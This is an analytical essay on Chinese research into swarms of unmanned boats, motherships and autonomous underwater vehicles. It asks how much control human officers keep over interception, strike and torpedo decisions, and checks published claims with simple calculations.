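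A computer is clearly better than an officer at dividing the task among the boats, especially when the intruder turns and the costs change every second. But people still influence the result, because someone has to define the cost. An engineer who adds a heavy penalty for crossing a ferry lane limits the mission, perhaps months in advance and without the officer's knowledge. *Collaborative Defense with Multiple USVs and UAVs Based on Swarm Intelligence*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, describes a variant from Shanghai University in which drones plan the boats' paths and reassign the boats for the greatest overall benefit, which someone also has to define beforehand.

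Newer work lets each boat decide more for itself. The 2026 review *Cooperative Control and Game-Theoretic Methods of Multiple Unmanned Surface Vehicles* covers methods from non-cooperative game theory, in which each boat pursues its own objective. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no boat can do better by changing only its own. The review presents these methods as a way to reconcile each boat's objective with the group's performance. An earlier version of its abstract, under the title *Cooperative control and game technology of multiple unmanned surface vehicles*, explicitly linked them to each boat's need to make its own decisions. Neither abstract mentions an operator, and both use "decision" to refer to how the boats act toward one another and toward an opponent.

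To close the ring, the boats need positions that move with the intruder. In a simple version, boat i aims for

sᵢ(t) = q(t) + ρ(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ)

where q is the intruder's position, ρ is the radius of the ring and θᵢ is the boat's place on it. Four boats would sit 90 degrees apart, and the ring tightens as ρ shrinks. This resembles the formula for a display formation, with the important difference that somebody else is steering the centre. Peng and colleagues point out that the pursuers know only where the target is now and cannot obtain its future position or speed. Most boats also have no sideways thrust, so they cannot simply slide into a gap.

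The officer's 50-metre limit sets the smallest permitted value of ρ. This gives the officer real control, provided the software always enforces the limit rather than trading it off against other goals. That is harder to guarantee when the boats learn their behaviour. *Research on Game Confrontation of Unmanned Surface Vehicles Swarm* describes boats that learn by trial and error in simulation to round up enemy boats, guided by a reward the designers choose. If the designers reward quick capture and barely penalise collisions, the boats may learn to ram their targets.

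Evidence that boats can carry out this step has improved in the past few years but is still thin. Peng and colleagues report that their university has tested target tracking and encirclement and has put seven boats into formations, including a ring. They add that few trials have been published and that many control methods still need testing. Shanghai University's research centre for unmanned marine equipment says that four of its boats and six drones completed a contest between attackers and defenders on a lake. Tao and colleagues report 94% success with two boats against two, but in simulation.

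Once the intruder is surrounded, somebody has to decide whether to question the crew, escort the vessel out, let it go or use force. If the officer's order covered only stopping the vessel, the boats should report and wait. The research covers this last step least. For a control engineer, the problem is solved once the boats hold a stable ring around the vessel. CICC lists events that should trigger a new plan, including a departure from the planned track, a communication failure and a change of target, but in each case the software makes the new plan. The operator may intervene, but no event requires the group to stop and ask the operator for instructions. A vehicle that loses its network must be able to continue its preset task, so a boat could go on blocking the fishing vessel after its officer can no longer see either one.

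### Moving the command centre forward

A single central controller for these decisions could be at a remote ground station, on a mothership or on cloud servers, according to Peng and colleagues. Such a controller needs a lot of bandwidth, and delays limit how large the group can grow. In *Design of Command and Control Architecture for Unmanned Vehicle Cluster* (2024), Hu, who works in a naval equipment office in Shanghai, proposes moving the command and control centre closer to the battlefield.

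Hu's method is edge computing, which means processing data near the sensors that collect it. In the anchorage, a computer in the group could analyse the continuous video from a boat's camera and send only a short message such as "vessel, 12 metres, heading north-east". The group could then react without waiting for a distant server. Hu promises faster processing and reaction from computing, storage and operation at the edge, and the abstract mentions no officer there.

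"Command centre" can mean either a room with officers in it or the computers that serve them. CICC lists the command and control centre and the operator's terminal as separate components, so an engineer could move one without the other. The computers can go forward without people. In *Data driven hybrid edge computing-based hierarchical task guidance for efficient maritime escorting*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2020) use the unmanned boats themselves as edge computers for an escort mission, so that the boats do not depend on remote cloud servers.

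On the available evidence, Hu's proposal moves the computing from shore to the boats but does not settle what role the person has. The change could help the officer, who would get a short, timely report instead of eight video streams, but it could also weaken the officer's control. When the analysis happened on shore, a person there could look at the raw pictures. If the boats send only conclusions, the officer has less to check, and the group may already have acted on a conclusion by the time it arrives. Designers could avoid this by having the boats attach an image to every contact they class as hostile, which would use some bandwidth but much less than a continuous stream.

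### Confirming and striking explosive boats

The division of labour is harder to maintain when the task is to destroy the intruder. Cheung and Au (2025), in *PLA Insights from Ukraine's Asymmetric USV Operations*, found that Chinese analysts see Ukraine's unmanned boats as a model for future naval warfare because they are cheap, stealthy and easy to mass-produce. 孙 (Sun Feng), whose concept for a defensive screen of boats and drones came up earlier, considers how to defend against such weapons. Explosive boats can arrive fast and in packs, which seems to leave little time to consult a person.

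In the abstract, the unmanned system confirms a suspect, with no mention of an operator. The platforms have "autonomous decision-making capabilities", and one of the concept's three slogans is "autonomous control". The journal's English version translates 即察即打, literally "strike as soon as detected", more mildly as "immediate response", which could also cover a warning or a blocking manoeuvre. An abstract may omit a step that its author takes for granted, but this one gives no basis for citing the concept as an example of human approval.

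孙's figures and tables show how the defence would work. Boats and drones patrol in layers and combine views from several cameras to locate small targets. An algorithm assigns defenders to attackers, and the defenders strike in two waves. The first wave faces four attackers, but the results give distances from the defended centre for only three of them, between about 10.2 and 11.5 kilometres. The fourth evidently survived, because it reappears in the second wave at 6.6 kilometres, along with two new attackers at 7.3 and 10.8 kilometres.

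These distances allow a rough check on the claim that there is no time to ask a person. 孙 gives the Ukrainian Magura V5 a top speed of 40 knots, or about 20.6 metres per second. If the distances mark where the defenders hit the attackers, the nearest attacker was still more than five minutes from the centre and the farthest about nine. An officer who took one more minute to look at a picture would have let an attacker come about 1.2 kilometres closer, and in this example the defence had time for that. If a single officer had to check all three boats of the second wave for a minute each, the last would gain about 3.7 kilometres, which is more serious but could still leave several minutes. The calculation leaves out weapons with only a brief chance to hit, and late detection in bad weather would shorten the time, but these numbers do not show that a person would be too slow.

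Larger attacks strengthen the case for using software, though mainly to assign defenders. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider explosive drones that far outnumber the defenders in *面向自杀式无人机饱和攻击的海空跨域无人协同反制策略*, published in the same issue of the journal. Their algorithm forms defenders into coalitions and moves members between them until the arrangement is stable. No staff officer could do that by hand during an attack. But the algorithm starts after a person or a system has classified the contacts as attackers, and allocating defenders quickly does not make that classification correct.

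*Research progress on maritime multi-domain counter-UxS protection system and key technologies*, a 2026 review of defences for naval formations, covers jamming and decoys as well as strikes. Jamming a suspicious boat does much less harm than blowing it up if the suspicion is wrong, so the software might jam first while an officer examines the contact. The officer would then have a better chance of preventing a mistaken strike without leaving the ship undefended.

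### Is setting a task the same as choosing a target?

An officer who orders the boats to stop any intruder has chosen a category of vessel, and software later determines which vessels belong to it. If a fishing boat appears at night, no person has decided that it is a target, and the officer may be asleep. The wider the area, the longer the mission and the vaguer the goal, the more of the choice the software makes, even though a person set the task. This objection is serious because there is an order, an officer who gave it and a record of both, so task-level control looks like human control from the outside.

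Neither Peng and colleagues nor the CICC standard addresses this objection. A defender could reply that commanders have always given orders by category. For example, a commander can order a sentry to stop anyone who crosses a fence, without choosing each person. But a sentry can recognise a lost child and understand that the order was never meant for that case. A boat will make that exception only if its designers anticipated the case or its software generalises well, and Peng and colleagues' poor opinion of target recognition is a reason to doubt both.

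A more persuasive reply is that tasks can be narrow. "Stop the grey trawler that left the pier at 23:10" comes close to naming a target, particularly if the officer has seen a picture of the trawler and the order expires within the hour. The boats could still divide the chase among themselves, which would save the officer the labour that justified the approach. But navies want swarms partly for long searches over large areas, where nobody can name the target beforehand. On those missions, the swarm would need to present each suspect to a person before treating it as a target.

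Defenders can also point out that many mistakes in an interception are reversible. If four boats surround a fishing crew by mistake, the crew loses an hour. This is a good argument for letting software start a chase on weak evidence, provided that the boats keep their distance and a person can call them off. It does not justify ramming, and it justifies 孙's strike on detection even less.

*Development Overview and Inspiration of Collaborative Application of Heterogeneous Unmanned Clusters* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how unsettled the position remains even among naval researchers. Its lead author works at the Naval Research Academy. The abstract calls unmanned swarms "fully autonomous" and recommends decentralising them, but it also recommends combining observations from crewed and unmanned platforms. That would give software better information and could give people a better view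 of what the swarm is pursuing. The abstract does not say whether those people should have a say in choosing the target.

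## The view that a crewed ship should direct the swarm

Cheung and Au report that Chinese analysts see short range as a basic limit of small unmanned boats, because a hull small enough to be hard to hit has little room for fuel and copes badly with open water. Such boats suit coastal work, but for operations far from home they would need a larger crewed ship to carry them. If that ship has to be there anyway, its officers could also direct the swarm.

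People on a nearby ship, unlike those ashore, can lift a boat out of the water, refuel it, give it a different sensor or weapon and send it out on a new task. Qiu and colleagues say this would require launch and recovery gear that works in rough conditions, precise guidance for docking under water, wireless charging and quick repair. A crew can also deal with breakdowns. Huanqiu lists three accidents in American tests in the summer of 2025, in which one unmanned boat ran out of control and overturned a tug, another lost power and a third hit a ship. Somebody has to fetch a boat that loses power, but the other two accidents show that unmanned boats can also endanger crews nearby.

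The radio link is shorter too. Radio signals that can carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the sea cuts them off. A common rule of thumb for the range in kilometres is

d ≈ 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With one antenna 20 metres up on a ship and another 3 metres up on a small boat, the link reaches about 25 kilometres. A person ashore could not use such a link to reach a boat in mid-ocean and would have to rely on satellites. Wei Dongxu, a military commentator for the state broadcaster, told Huanqiu's readers that "unmanned plus crewed" would be the winning combination at sea, but that unmanned ships need a large and advanced satellite network to be fully effective. A nearby command ship would make the swarm less dependent on that network.

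Aerial drones can extend the range of the direct link. *Design of Ocean Wide Area Communication System Based on Shipborne Drones*, a Chinese proposal for ocean research, has a mother ship deploy batches of unmanned boats and use aerial drones to relay their signals. The system works at 800 and 1,400 megahertz and carries video, survey data and information on the boats' condition. By the same rule of thumb, a drone at 500 metres could reach a small boat nearly 100 kilometres away. An officer on the ship could then watch video from far beyond the horizon, as long as nobody shot down the drone.

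### Carrying and commanding

The word "mothership" covers two jobs, carrying vehicles and commanding them, and one ship need not do both. A ship that carries vehicles also maintains them, so it needs cranes, ramps, hangars and fuel, but the officer directing them may be hundreds of kilometres away. A ship that commands vehicles may carry none. It needs a room where officers can see the data the vehicles send back, and those officers need the authority to change the vehicles' orders.

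A police command centre planned the route for the L30 patrol off Zhuhai. If a ship had carried the boats to the patrol area, the police would still have been in command. Most of the evidence about Chinese motherships concerns their role as carriers, because photographs can show a hangar or a ramp but not a chain of command.

### Zhu Hai Yun

The Zhu Hai Yun entered service at Gaolan Port in Zhuhai on 12 January 2023. China Services Info's *World's 1st smart unmanned vessel starts operations in Zhuhai* (2023), which carries the city's own description, lists the owner as the Southern Marine Science and Engineering Guangdong Laboratory, a civilian research body. The ship is 88.5 metres long and 14 metres wide and displaces about 2,000 tonnes. Tropical Hainan's *World's First Intelligent Unmanned Mother Ship Zhuhaiyun Completes Mission* gives a displacement of 2,100 tonnes, a top speed of 18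 knots and an economical speed of 13 knots.

The city calls it the first scientific expedition vessel with remote control and autonomous navigation in open water. That description does not cover harbours and crowded channels, where most of the difficult steering decisions arise. *Autonomous Drone Carrier*, a short item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the ship plans its path and avoids hazards using satellite data and its own sensors, and that remote operators can take over. The item also calls it a naval ship, which does not fit the ship's ownership.

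All of this describes how the ship steers itself, but the published accounts contain little about who or what directs the vehicles it carries. *Autonomous Drone Carrier* describes the ship as controlling a swarm of onboard drones, but does not explain whether a person aboard, a person ashore or software gives the orders. The ship can sail under remote control, so its designers clearly allowed for people to be elsewhere. China's best-known mothership is therefore a poor example for anyone who wants officers at sea next to the swarm. Scientists are probably aboard during expeditions, but the design does not depend on them.

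It is also hard to establish what the ship has carried. When the ship was launched in 2022, South China Morning Post's *China's world-first drone carrier is a new 'marine species'* reported that it had room for dozens of aerial drones, unmanned boats and submersibles. Most would have to be small, since eleven L30s, each 7.5 metres long, would nearly fill the ship's length if placed end to end. Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW*, written at delivery, describes the planned surface craft as a mix of diesel, wave-powered and solar-powered types for research and monitoring.

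*Skirting the Shores*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that the ship's unmanned boats and underwater gliders carry instruments such as side-scan sonar, which builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes of sound sent out to both sides. Chinese naval researchers have identified this sonar as useful for finding mines and submarines, so a single seabed survey can serve both science and the navy. Tropical Hainan describes one voyage after the ship's delivery as a scientific expedition, which ended with its first call at Sanya, on Hainan island. Neither account gives the number of vehicles that worked together at once.

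The South China Morning Post also relayed a claim that the Zhu Hai Yun can quickly "intercept, besiege and expel" intruders, but no published account describes the ship chasing anyone. The wording is close to that of Yunzhou Tech's film of six fast boats, released the year before, and according to CSIS the company helped to design the ship, so the claim may originally have been about the boats.

CSIS suggests also using the ship as a platform for live tests of networked swarms. It would be well suited to an experiment comparing command from the ship with command from shore. Researchers could have the same vehicles run the same search twice, once with an operator aboard the ship and once with an operator in Zhuhai, and count how many contacts each operator checked and how often each had to correct the software. The results would be better evidence for or against a crewed command ship than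 anything published so far.

### One destroyer against eight

In early 2025 several outlets reported a simulated battle in which one ship commanded the unmanned craft and others carried them. The EurAsian Times places it a few hundred kilometres east of Taiwan. A Type 055, China's largest class of destroyer, faced eight American Arleigh Burke destroyers, accompanied by two unmanned motherships that released 32 aerial drones and 14 unmanned boats. The newspaper reports that the whole network was called a "kill web". The China Ship Development and Design Center, the Wuhan institute that works closely with the fleet, ran the simulation with Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Xataka On's *China Has Simulated a Battle Involving Its Type 055 Destroyer* names Yu Minghui, an AI expert, as the team's leader.

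The team published its results in the *Chinese Journal of Ship Research* on 13 January, according to the Vietnamese site Soha. Secondary reports differ on the details. StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2025) says the Chinese navy conducted the simulation with the university, and does not mention the design centre. It calls the two motherships drone boats, while Soha describes them as semi-submersible, riding with most of the hull under water. Soha also links them to a narrow hull about 65 metres long that satellites had photographed at the Huangpu shipyard in Guangzhou. It may have combined the simulation and the shipyard sighting into one story.

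The accounts agree at least on the forces involved. StrategyPage reports that each mothership had sixteen aerial drones and seven seagoing ones, which adds up to the same totals. Each drone could do some damage to an American destroyer and knock out some of its weapons and sensors. The Type 055 intercepted all 32 cruise and anti-ship missiles that the American ships fired, and could still launch another salvo of missiles and drones.

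Thirty-two missiles from eight destroyers is four each. An Arleigh Burke has at least 90 launch cells, though many of them would hold defensive missiles, so this is a restrained attack from ships that are supposed to be fighting for their lives. The perfect defence also needs explaining. If the destroyer stops each missile with probability p, and one interception does not affect the next, it stops all 32 with probability

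P = p³²

If the destroyer has a 90 percent chance of stopping each missile, P, its chance of escaping untouched, is about 3 percent. P rises to about 19 percent at 95 percent per missile and about 73 percent at 99 percent. The destroyer needs a success rate of nearly 98 percent per missile to have an even chance of escaping untouched. A single run with no hits could be luck, but a thousand would mean that the team had assumed an almost flawless defence. None of these reports gives the number of runs. StrategyPage reports that American naval officers called the simulation inaccurate and unrealistic, and the small salvo alone would justify some of that criticism.

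Soha reports that the destroyer's command centre directed the unmanned craft. If so, the only crew in the Chinese force directed 48 unmanned craft, including the two motherships, while defending their own ship against missiles. Such a crew would have little time to examine each target that a drone proposed. Soha also writes that AI might allow such vessels to share data, locate targets and fire "on a common order", but neither Soha nor the other reports identify who gave the order in the simulation. A person in the destroyer may have approved every shot, or the software may have fired for both sides, as is common in studies of this kind.

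It would also help to know how the destroyer fared without its unmanned companions. If it stopped all 32 missiles by itself, the companions helped it attack but did little to help it survive. A fair test of a command ship would compare the same battle fought by the destroyer alone, by the destroyer commanding the swarm, and by the same swarm commanded from shore.

### A 200-metre ship in a dry dock

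Satellite images that circulated in early September 2026 show a much larger vessel under construction in China. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Mothership Could Change Undersea Warfare* gives its length as about 656 feet (200 metres) and its beam as 98 feet (30 metres). The ship appears to have several decks connected by ramps, like a car carrier. It also appears to have a well deck, a space at the stern that can be flooded so that craft can float in and out, and what looks like a large hangar forward of it. The purpose of the rows of poles along the upper hull is unclear.

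SlashGear says unnamed observers are "quite confident" that the ship will carry extra-large underwater vehicles, though its purpose is unconfirmed. The inference is plausible, because a hangar next to a well deck would suit long, heavy craft that have to enter and leave through the water. But amphibious ships also have well decks, and ramps suit trucks and armoured vehicles. The ship is also unfinished, so its design could change, and an interior seen from orbit through a gap in the deck is easy to misread.

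SlashGear estimates that the hangar could hold four vehicles. The two extra-large types that China showed at its September 2025 parade are about 18 to 20 metres long, so two rows of two would take up about 40 metres of the 200-metre hull. China has reportedly tested vehicles twice as long, and four of those would have to lie side by side or fill a much longer hangar. The estimate therefore depends on which of these vehicles the ship is meant to carry, if any.

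The range argument for motherships is weaker for extra-large vehicles, which can travel thousands of kilometres by themselves. A carrier would be useful to them mainly as a forward base, where they could be serviced between missions without a long trip home. SlashGear suggests those missions could include minelaying, surveillance and attack. None of this requires anyone aboard the carrier to command the vehicles. The images show features for carrying them, but even complete photographs of the finished ship would not show who will decide what the vehicles do after they leave it.

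### How naval researchers divide command

Qiu's team at the Naval Research Academy published a second paper on the subject, *Cross-domain Collaborative Application and Technology Development of Maritime Unmanned Systems* (Qiu, Meng and colleagues, 2024). It covers principles and methods for using unmanned craft together in the air, on the surface and under water, and the technologies that still need work. In the abstract, the team assigns no decisions to people or to machines. The foreign trials it lists in the paper are more revealing, because they show what the researchers thought worth studying.

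Three of the eleven projects and exercises in the list include a crewed ship or aircraft. In a 2016 American project, one command system was to control several aerial, surface and underwater vehicles, with a crewed helicopter taking part. In a 2021 exercise, a crewed American littoral combat ship, a small warship for coastal waters, worked with medium-sized unmanned vessels and a large drone to explore how crewed and unmanned forces could fight together. A 2022 exercise brought crewed ships together with more than 80 types of unmanned system. The descriptions cover networks, shared pictures of the situation and a common control system that could direct many vehicles, but they don't include what the person at the console decided.

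One project in the list aimed to connect a vehicle more than 30 metres under water with an aircraft over 27 kilometres away, at a rate of at least one kilobyte per second. At that minimum rate, a one-line report arrives at once but a 100-kilobyte photograph takes 100 seconds, so an officer on a command ship would get the software's conclusion well before the evidence for it.

The list warrants some care because the team's two papers differ in their accounts of what is probably the same work. The 2023 paper describes an American demonstration in 2017 in which one control system guided eight unmanned vehicles to locate and attack an underwater target. The 2024 paper describes six types of vehicle under the same control system, dates the project to 2018 and calls the attack simulated. A reader of the 2023 paper alone could think that the vehicles had used weapons.

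The 2023 paper states more directly that people must still command and intervene. Qiu and colleagues add that surface and underwater craft need different methods of command, which makes a mixed group harder to direct than a group of boats alone. They expect people and machines working together to be the main way of using unmanned equipment for some time.

The team's reason is that unmanned craft will not match the intelligence of crewed ones in the short term, and that combining the two makes up the difference. This justifies a role for people only for as long as the machines need help. The team's sequence for development rests on the same assumption, moving from small groups to large ones, from one domain to several, and from few people to none. A crewed command ship belongs to the early stages of that sequence. The paper offers little support for the view that a person should direct the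 swarm on principle, however good the software becomes.

Qiu and colleagues recommend two models for the swarm's command structure, a formation of surface warships and a group of animals in nature. A naval formation has a commander, and each captain knows who takes over if that commander is lost, but fish in a shoal respond to their neighbours without a commander. The paper presents both models as ways to make a swarm orderly and adaptable, and does not choose between them.

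### The "super-brain"

Officers on a crewed ship directing a swarm would receive tracks, pictures and status reports from dozens of craft at once, more than they could read. Chinese naval researchers expect software to deal with this. In February 2025, Ding Zhenguo, Huang Peirong and Jiang Haitao wrote in *Ship Electronic Engineering* about "超脑化"辅助决策, which Cheung and Au translate as "'super-brain'-enabled decision-making". Cheung and Au report that these researchers consider the development inevitable and expect command to depend heavily on AI that can calculate, perceive and, eventually, think.

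The translation loses a nuance of 辅助, which means "auxiliary" or "assisting". A more literal version would be "super-brain assistance for decisions". Nominally, the commander still decides and the software helps. Whether this is true on a ship depends on the software's stage of development. Software that calculates can work out which boat will reach a position first, which few officers would want to do by hand. Software that perceives can report that a contact looks like a fishing boat, and an officer can check the report against the picture. Once the software also judges what the fishing boat intends and how to respond, the officer has to weigh that judgement against their own, which draws on far less data.

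How much choice the officer has then depends on the details of the system's design. Suppose a vessel approaches the eight boats at the anchorage and the system offers three plans: surround it from the north, surround it from the south, or wait until it has passed a buoy and then surround it. The log will record the officer's selection as a human decision, even though all three plans assume that the vessel is an intruder. The officer would have a real choice if the system also offered the option of sending one boat to look and displayed the evidence for its classification. If the plan goes ahead unless the officer objects in time, the officer is on the loop at best, however the recommendation is worded.

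Speed and numbers limit the choice further. *Research on Autonomous Decision Method of Multi Unmanned System*, a paper in the catalogue of the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes a simulated submarine hunt in which software directed at least 50 unmanned craft of three types and took 250 milliseconds to generate instructions. The software used a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions. The whole task, "search this area", is at the top, smaller tasks are below it, and single actions, such as moving to a point or switching on a sonar, are at the ends of the branches. The program keeps checking the conditions and switches to another branch when one of them changes, for instance when a vehicle drops out or a sonar picks up a contact.

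No one can approve every instruction, whether from a nearby ship or from an office in Beijing. If an officer spent ten seconds checking one instruction for each of 50 craft, it would take more than eight minutes, and by then most of the instructions would be out of date. The paper lists the lighter load on command as an advantage, which it is for movements in a search. An officer can still approve the search area and the plan, and can ask to be consulted before certain actions.

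This weakens the case for putting the officer at sea. If the officer only accepts recommendations, a short radio link to the swarm adds very little, because a distant officer could accept them just as well over a slower link. Being close is valuable when the people aboard can know or do things that the software can't. They can look at a suspicious vessel through the ship's own cameras, call it on the radio in a language its crew understands, or send a party to board it. The 2024 survey *Maritime Manned/unmanned Collaborative Systems and Key Technologies* describes a conflict between autonomy and controllability. A super-brain could make that conflict worse by giving officers control that they rarely have grounds to use.

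### If the command ship is lost

A ship large enough to carry and direct a swarm is much easier to find than the swarm. Cheung and Au report that Chinese analysts expect larger carrier vessels to increase the risk of detection. The press reported on the ship in the dry dock before it was finished, although a ship in a dock is far easier to find than one at sea.

The radio signals a crewed ship uses to direct a swarm can also reveal the ship's position. Some Chinese experts recommend copying a Russian system that detects unmanned boats by tracing their control signals. A command ship exchanging video and orders with thirty craft would be transmitting for much of the time, and an enemy with similar equipment could look for it in the same way.

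The war in the Black Sea has shown that unmanned boats can sink a crewed ship. In March 2024, Ukrainian Magura V5 boats sank the Russian patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*. According to Cheung and Au, the ship reportedly cost about 65 million dollars and each boat less than 300,000, so the price of the ship would have bought more than 200 boats. Chinese analysts note that close-in guns and missiles run out of ammunition quickly against a swarm, which leaves the ship open to the next wave. *Research Progress on Maritime Multi-Domain Counter-Unmanned Protection Systems and Key Technologies*, a Chinese review of defences against unmanned craft, treats high-value targets at sea as exposed to craft that are hard to detect and can attack from several domains at once. However, the successful Ukrainian attacks were night-time surprises, and an alert crew might have done better.

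Keeping the command ship well back makes it safer but reduces the advantage of having it near the swarm. At 25 kilometres, about the limit of the direct radio link in the earlier example, an attacking boat travelling at 40 knots, close to the Magura's top speed, needs some 20 minutes to reach the ship. At 100 kilometres, with a drone relaying the signals, it needs about 80 minutes. The crew gains an hour of warning but depends on the drone. Anti-ship missiles cover either distance in minutes. If the ship moves even farther away, it has to use satellites, and its officers are then not much better placed to direct the swarm than officers ashore.

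The Chinese simulation dealt with this danger by putting the commander in a powerful warship that stopped every missile. Other authors assume that units will be lost and want the swarm to survive the losses. Sun and colleagues recommend a decentralised swarm, which losing any single unit could not paralyse. They also want more simulator training in controlling operations, which implies that people will still control them. Meng Xiangyao, one of Sun's co-authors, also co-wrote both papers by Qiu's team, including the one in which the team insists that people must be able to command and intervene. He and his colleagues may see no contradiction, since a swarm could take orders from a ship while the ship is there and organise itself once it is gone.

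Li and colleagues approach the problem from control engineering. Two of the four directions they recommend are control under limited communication and "intelligent fault-tolerant control". These are sensible answers to the loss of a vehicle or a link, but losing the commander is a different sort of failure. A decentralised swarm can fill the gap in its formation and redistribute the work, but it cannot replace the officer who has the authority to change its orders.

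None of these proposals specifies what would take command if the crewed ship were lost. Warships have long had an order of succession, and a navy could write one for a swarm. If the ship stopped communicating, command would pass to a second ship, then to a shore headquarters, and finally to no one. The difficulty is deciding what the boats should do at that last stage. If they stop and go home, the enemy can defeat thirty boats by sinking one ship, which gives it a strong reason to attack that ship. If they continue the attack, the enemy gains less by sinking the ship, but the swarm fights with no person in charge. As a compromise, a navy could let the boats keep searching and reporting but have their permission to use force lapse. A second ship or an aircraft could then contact the boats on the surface and take command, but a submerged vehicle might not detect the loss of its command ship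 until it next surfaced or signaled and got no reply.

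## The view that underwater vehicles must decide alone

A submerged vehicle may be out of contact for most of its mission even when nothing has gone wrong. Some Chinese researchers conclude that it has to find and identify its target and choose what to do without asking anyone. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), all five of them at the Navy Submarine Academy, say this most plainly in *Demand and Method Discussions for Intelligent Decisions of Torpedo Attacking*, where they write that an armed underwater vehicle has to make its torpedo attack decisions by itself. They also treat this ability as the foundation for autonomous fighting in groups.

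### From a weak link to a lone decision

Ma and colleagues describe underwater links as slow, unreliable and limited in bandwidth. On a crewed submarine, the commander, with a computer's help, keeps adjusting the boat's movements as the situation changes. They write that an unmanned vehicle cannot count on a distant person for those adjustments, so its software has to make them.

The link also has too little bandwidth for most sonar data. *AUV-Based Side-Scan Sonar Real-Time Method for Underwater-Target Detection* (2023), a paper from two Chinese navy schools and Wuhan University, starts from the problem that a vehicle cannot send its sonar data back through the water in real time, so people elsewhere cannot detect targets in real time either. Judging by the title, its solution is to detect targets aboard the vehicle. Limited bandwidth is a good reason to let software find and describe an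 object, but a much weaker reason to let it attack one, because the vehicle could still send people a short description of the object.

Ma and colleagues add that an attack depends on surprise, so the vehicle has to decide quickly from few observations. The time available depends on the target. A submarine moving at 10 knots takes about half an hour to cross a circle 10 kilometres wide, which is long enough for an officer with a live picture to examine it. But a vehicle without a live link may have to surface, transmit, wait for an answer and dive again, and the submarine may be gone by then. The shortage of time therefore comes mostly from the poor link.

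Another reason is that the vehicles have no crew, which would matter even with a perfect link. Liang Guolong, a professor at Harbin Engineering University, makes this argument in a paper quoted at length in the South China Morning Post's *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s*. On a crewed submarine, sonar operators retune their equipment as the surroundings change and use their own eyes and ears to judge whether a vessel is friendly, and the captain makes the final decision. An uncrewed vehicle has to do all this itself. Liang writes that subsystems such as information acquisition, target detection, assessment and the control of the vehicle's settings "must have completely independent decision-making capabilities". The quoted passage does not mention firing, but his "such as" leaves room for it.

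Researchers also argue for autonomy in groups of vehicles on the grounds that distributed control is robust. *Advance into Ocean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a review from Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends distributed control under water because fish, reefs and irregular currents can disturb the vehicles. This supports autonomy in steering and staying together. The review also lists coastal defence as a use, in which groups of vehicles would both find and strike quiet submarines, but it does not discuss who would authorise the strike.

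These arguments make a strong case that a submerged vehicle has to navigate, tune its sonar and sort sounds by itself. To conclude that it must also fire by itself, one has to assume that letting a target escape is worse than sometimes hitting the wrong one, and Ma and colleagues do not argue for this. A vehicle that cannot reach its operators could instead follow the target, or record it and report later. Ma and colleagues themselves describe vehicles that find a target and guide other forces to it. A navy at war might accept the assumption for a stretch of sea that it believes only enemy submarines use. In peacetime, one mistaken torpedo could start a war, while missing a submarine would usually mean losing only some information.

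### The torpedo trial of 2010

The best-known evidence that a vehicle can do the whole job alone is a trial reported by Liang's team. In 2021 the South China Morning Post wrote that the team had just published a paper in the *Journal of Harbin Engineering University* that partly declassified a military-funded project. The newspaper dates the trial to 2010.

In its account, the vehicle patrolled about 10 metres below the surface along a preset route. The team had placed a dummy craft that imitated a submarine's noise. When its sonar picked up the sound, the vehicle switched to a combat mode, circled in a hexagonal pattern and pointed its sonar at various sound sources. Software filtered out background noise and tried to identify the target. The vehicle then fired a torpedo without a warhead and hit the dummy, having received no human instructions at any stage.

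The newspaper attributes this sequence to the researchers but tells most of it in its own words. It quotes their central claim, that they simulated tracking and sinking a submarine "with the complete absence of humans in an open environment", and reports that they called this China's first such attempt. The researchers gave no precise site, but the newspaper inferred from partial coordinates on a map in their paper that the trial took place off Fujian province, in or near the Taiwan Strait.

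Some of the newspaper's other wording also goes further than its account supports. A line under the headline suggests that the vehicle could identify the "origin" of the dummy craft, which a reader could take to mean its nationality. The article describes only an attempt to determine the target's "nature", and telling a submarine from background noise is much easier than telling a Chinese submarine from a foreign one. The term "artificial intelligence" is also vague, and for a vehicle built by 2010 it could mean fairly simple signal processing and fixed rules.

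*China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago*, an article from the American defence news site TWZ, reports stronger doubts from David Hambling, a technology writer for *Forbes*. Hambling noted that the journal's website did not list the paper at the time. He thought it unlikely that an academic institute would handle a torpedo in early tests, even an unarmed one, and suggested that the launch may have been entirely simulated. TWZ could not confirm the location either, and noted that the newspaper had previously reported on extraordinary Chinese weapons that never materialised.

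TWZ also gives reasons to take the report seriously. Harbin Engineering University began in 1953 as a military engineering institute of the PLA and has kept close ties to it, so work with a torpedo would be less unusual there than at most universities. The paper's absence from the journal's public index is weak evidence against the report, since a journal might leave out a formerly classified paper. The newspaper names the author and the journal, quotes several passages and describes a map, so a paper probably existed. Hambling's doubt about the torpedo is harder to dismiss. If the launch was simulated, the vehicle may still have detected and classified a real sound in the water, but a computer would have calculated the hit.

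Even if everything happened as reported, the trial was an easy test of the judgement that matters most. A vehicle on a real patrol hears many things that are not enemy submarines. The chance that an alarm is correct depends heavily on how rare the real targets are:

P = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Here d is the share of enemy submarines that the software recognises, f is the share of other sounds that it mistakes for one, and b is the share of enemy submarines among everything it hears. Suppose the software recognises 95 percent of enemy submarines and mistakes only 2 percent of other sounds for one, which would be very good. If one sound in 200 comes from an enemy submarine, P is about 19 percent, so roughly four alarms in five are false. In the trial, the team had put a dummy target in the water. The newspaper mentions various sources of sound but no merchant ship or friendly submarine that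 the vehicle had to leave alone. If the dummy was the only thing nearby that sounded like a vessel, almost any alarm would have been correct.

The newspaper also reports a single hit without giving the number of attempts. A team whose vehicle succeeded 30 percent of the time would need only three or four tries, on average, to get one. The newspaper gives no details of size, power supply or performance, so outsiders cannot compare the vehicle with later Chinese models.

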